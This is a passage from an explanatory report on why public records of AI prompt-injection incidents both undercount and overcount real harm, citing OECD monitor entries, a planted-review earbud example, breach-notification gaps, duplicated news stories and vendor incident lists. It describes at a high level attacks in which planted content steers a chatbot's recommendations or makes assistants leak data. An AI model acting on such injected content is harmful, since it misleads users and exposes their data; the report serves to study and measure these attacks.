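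- OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) describes Grok's use as "directly linked to harm", although the known leaks came from the researchers' tests.
- OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) covers the August flaw in Copilot Personal but wrongly adds the workplace version.

Each of these entries in the monitor began with a real finding, but using them to count victims would mean counting demonstrations as harm.

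### Why many incidents may go unrecorded

A biased recommendation is hard to detect, even for the person who receives it. Suppose a planted review makes a chatbot recommend certain earbuds to 45% of shoppers instead of 25%. Out of 1,000 shoppers, 450 now get the recommendation, but 250 of them would have got it anyway. The other 200 can't tell that they were affected, because the recommendation looks the same to all 450.

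The company that runs the chatbot could investigate by repeating the question with and without the review, but would first need a reason to suspect that review. Outsiders cannot do this for real conversations because the logs are private. They can only try similar questions, and by then the review or the model may have changed.

The company usually would not have to tell anyone either, because breach-notification laws like the ones that applied to Meta cover personal data. If a chatbot recommends the wrong earbuds because of a planted review, no personal data leaks, so the case would not appear in Maine's records even if it affected as many people as the Instagram takeovers did.

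Attackers also have reason to keep quiet, since a method is worth more while the company does not know about it. The Instagram method spread widely on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the problem. If the hackers had only sold account names and left famous accounts alone, the problem might have taken longer to become public.

### Why the public record also exaggerates

One finding can produce many reports. The news site IT Brief New Zealand published *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) on 30 July, and the same story appeared on SecurityBrief UK and CMOtech Asia. Those three pages, the original report and Underhill's article two weeks later all describe one set of forum advertisements. A reader who found all five might wrongly conclude that several organisations had detected a wave of attacks.

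Errors spread in the same way, as when SC Media repeated Ars Technica's mistake about Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Some security vendors list flaws found by researchers as attacks or incidents. Akto includes ForcedLeak in a list of leading AI attacks, although ForcedLeak was a flaw that security researchers found in Salesforce's AI agents. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* appears in a collection of AI security incidents, although nobody is known to have used the flaw against a real victim. Both pages describe real weaknesses, but they are poor evidence of how often attacks happen.

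Severity scores can mislead too. The UNU article calls the Copilot Personal flaw critical but gives its score as 8.8 out of 10, which the scoring system classes as high (critical starts at 9.0). The score estimates how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw, not how often attackers use it, so a flaw that nobody has used can score higher than one that criminals use every day.
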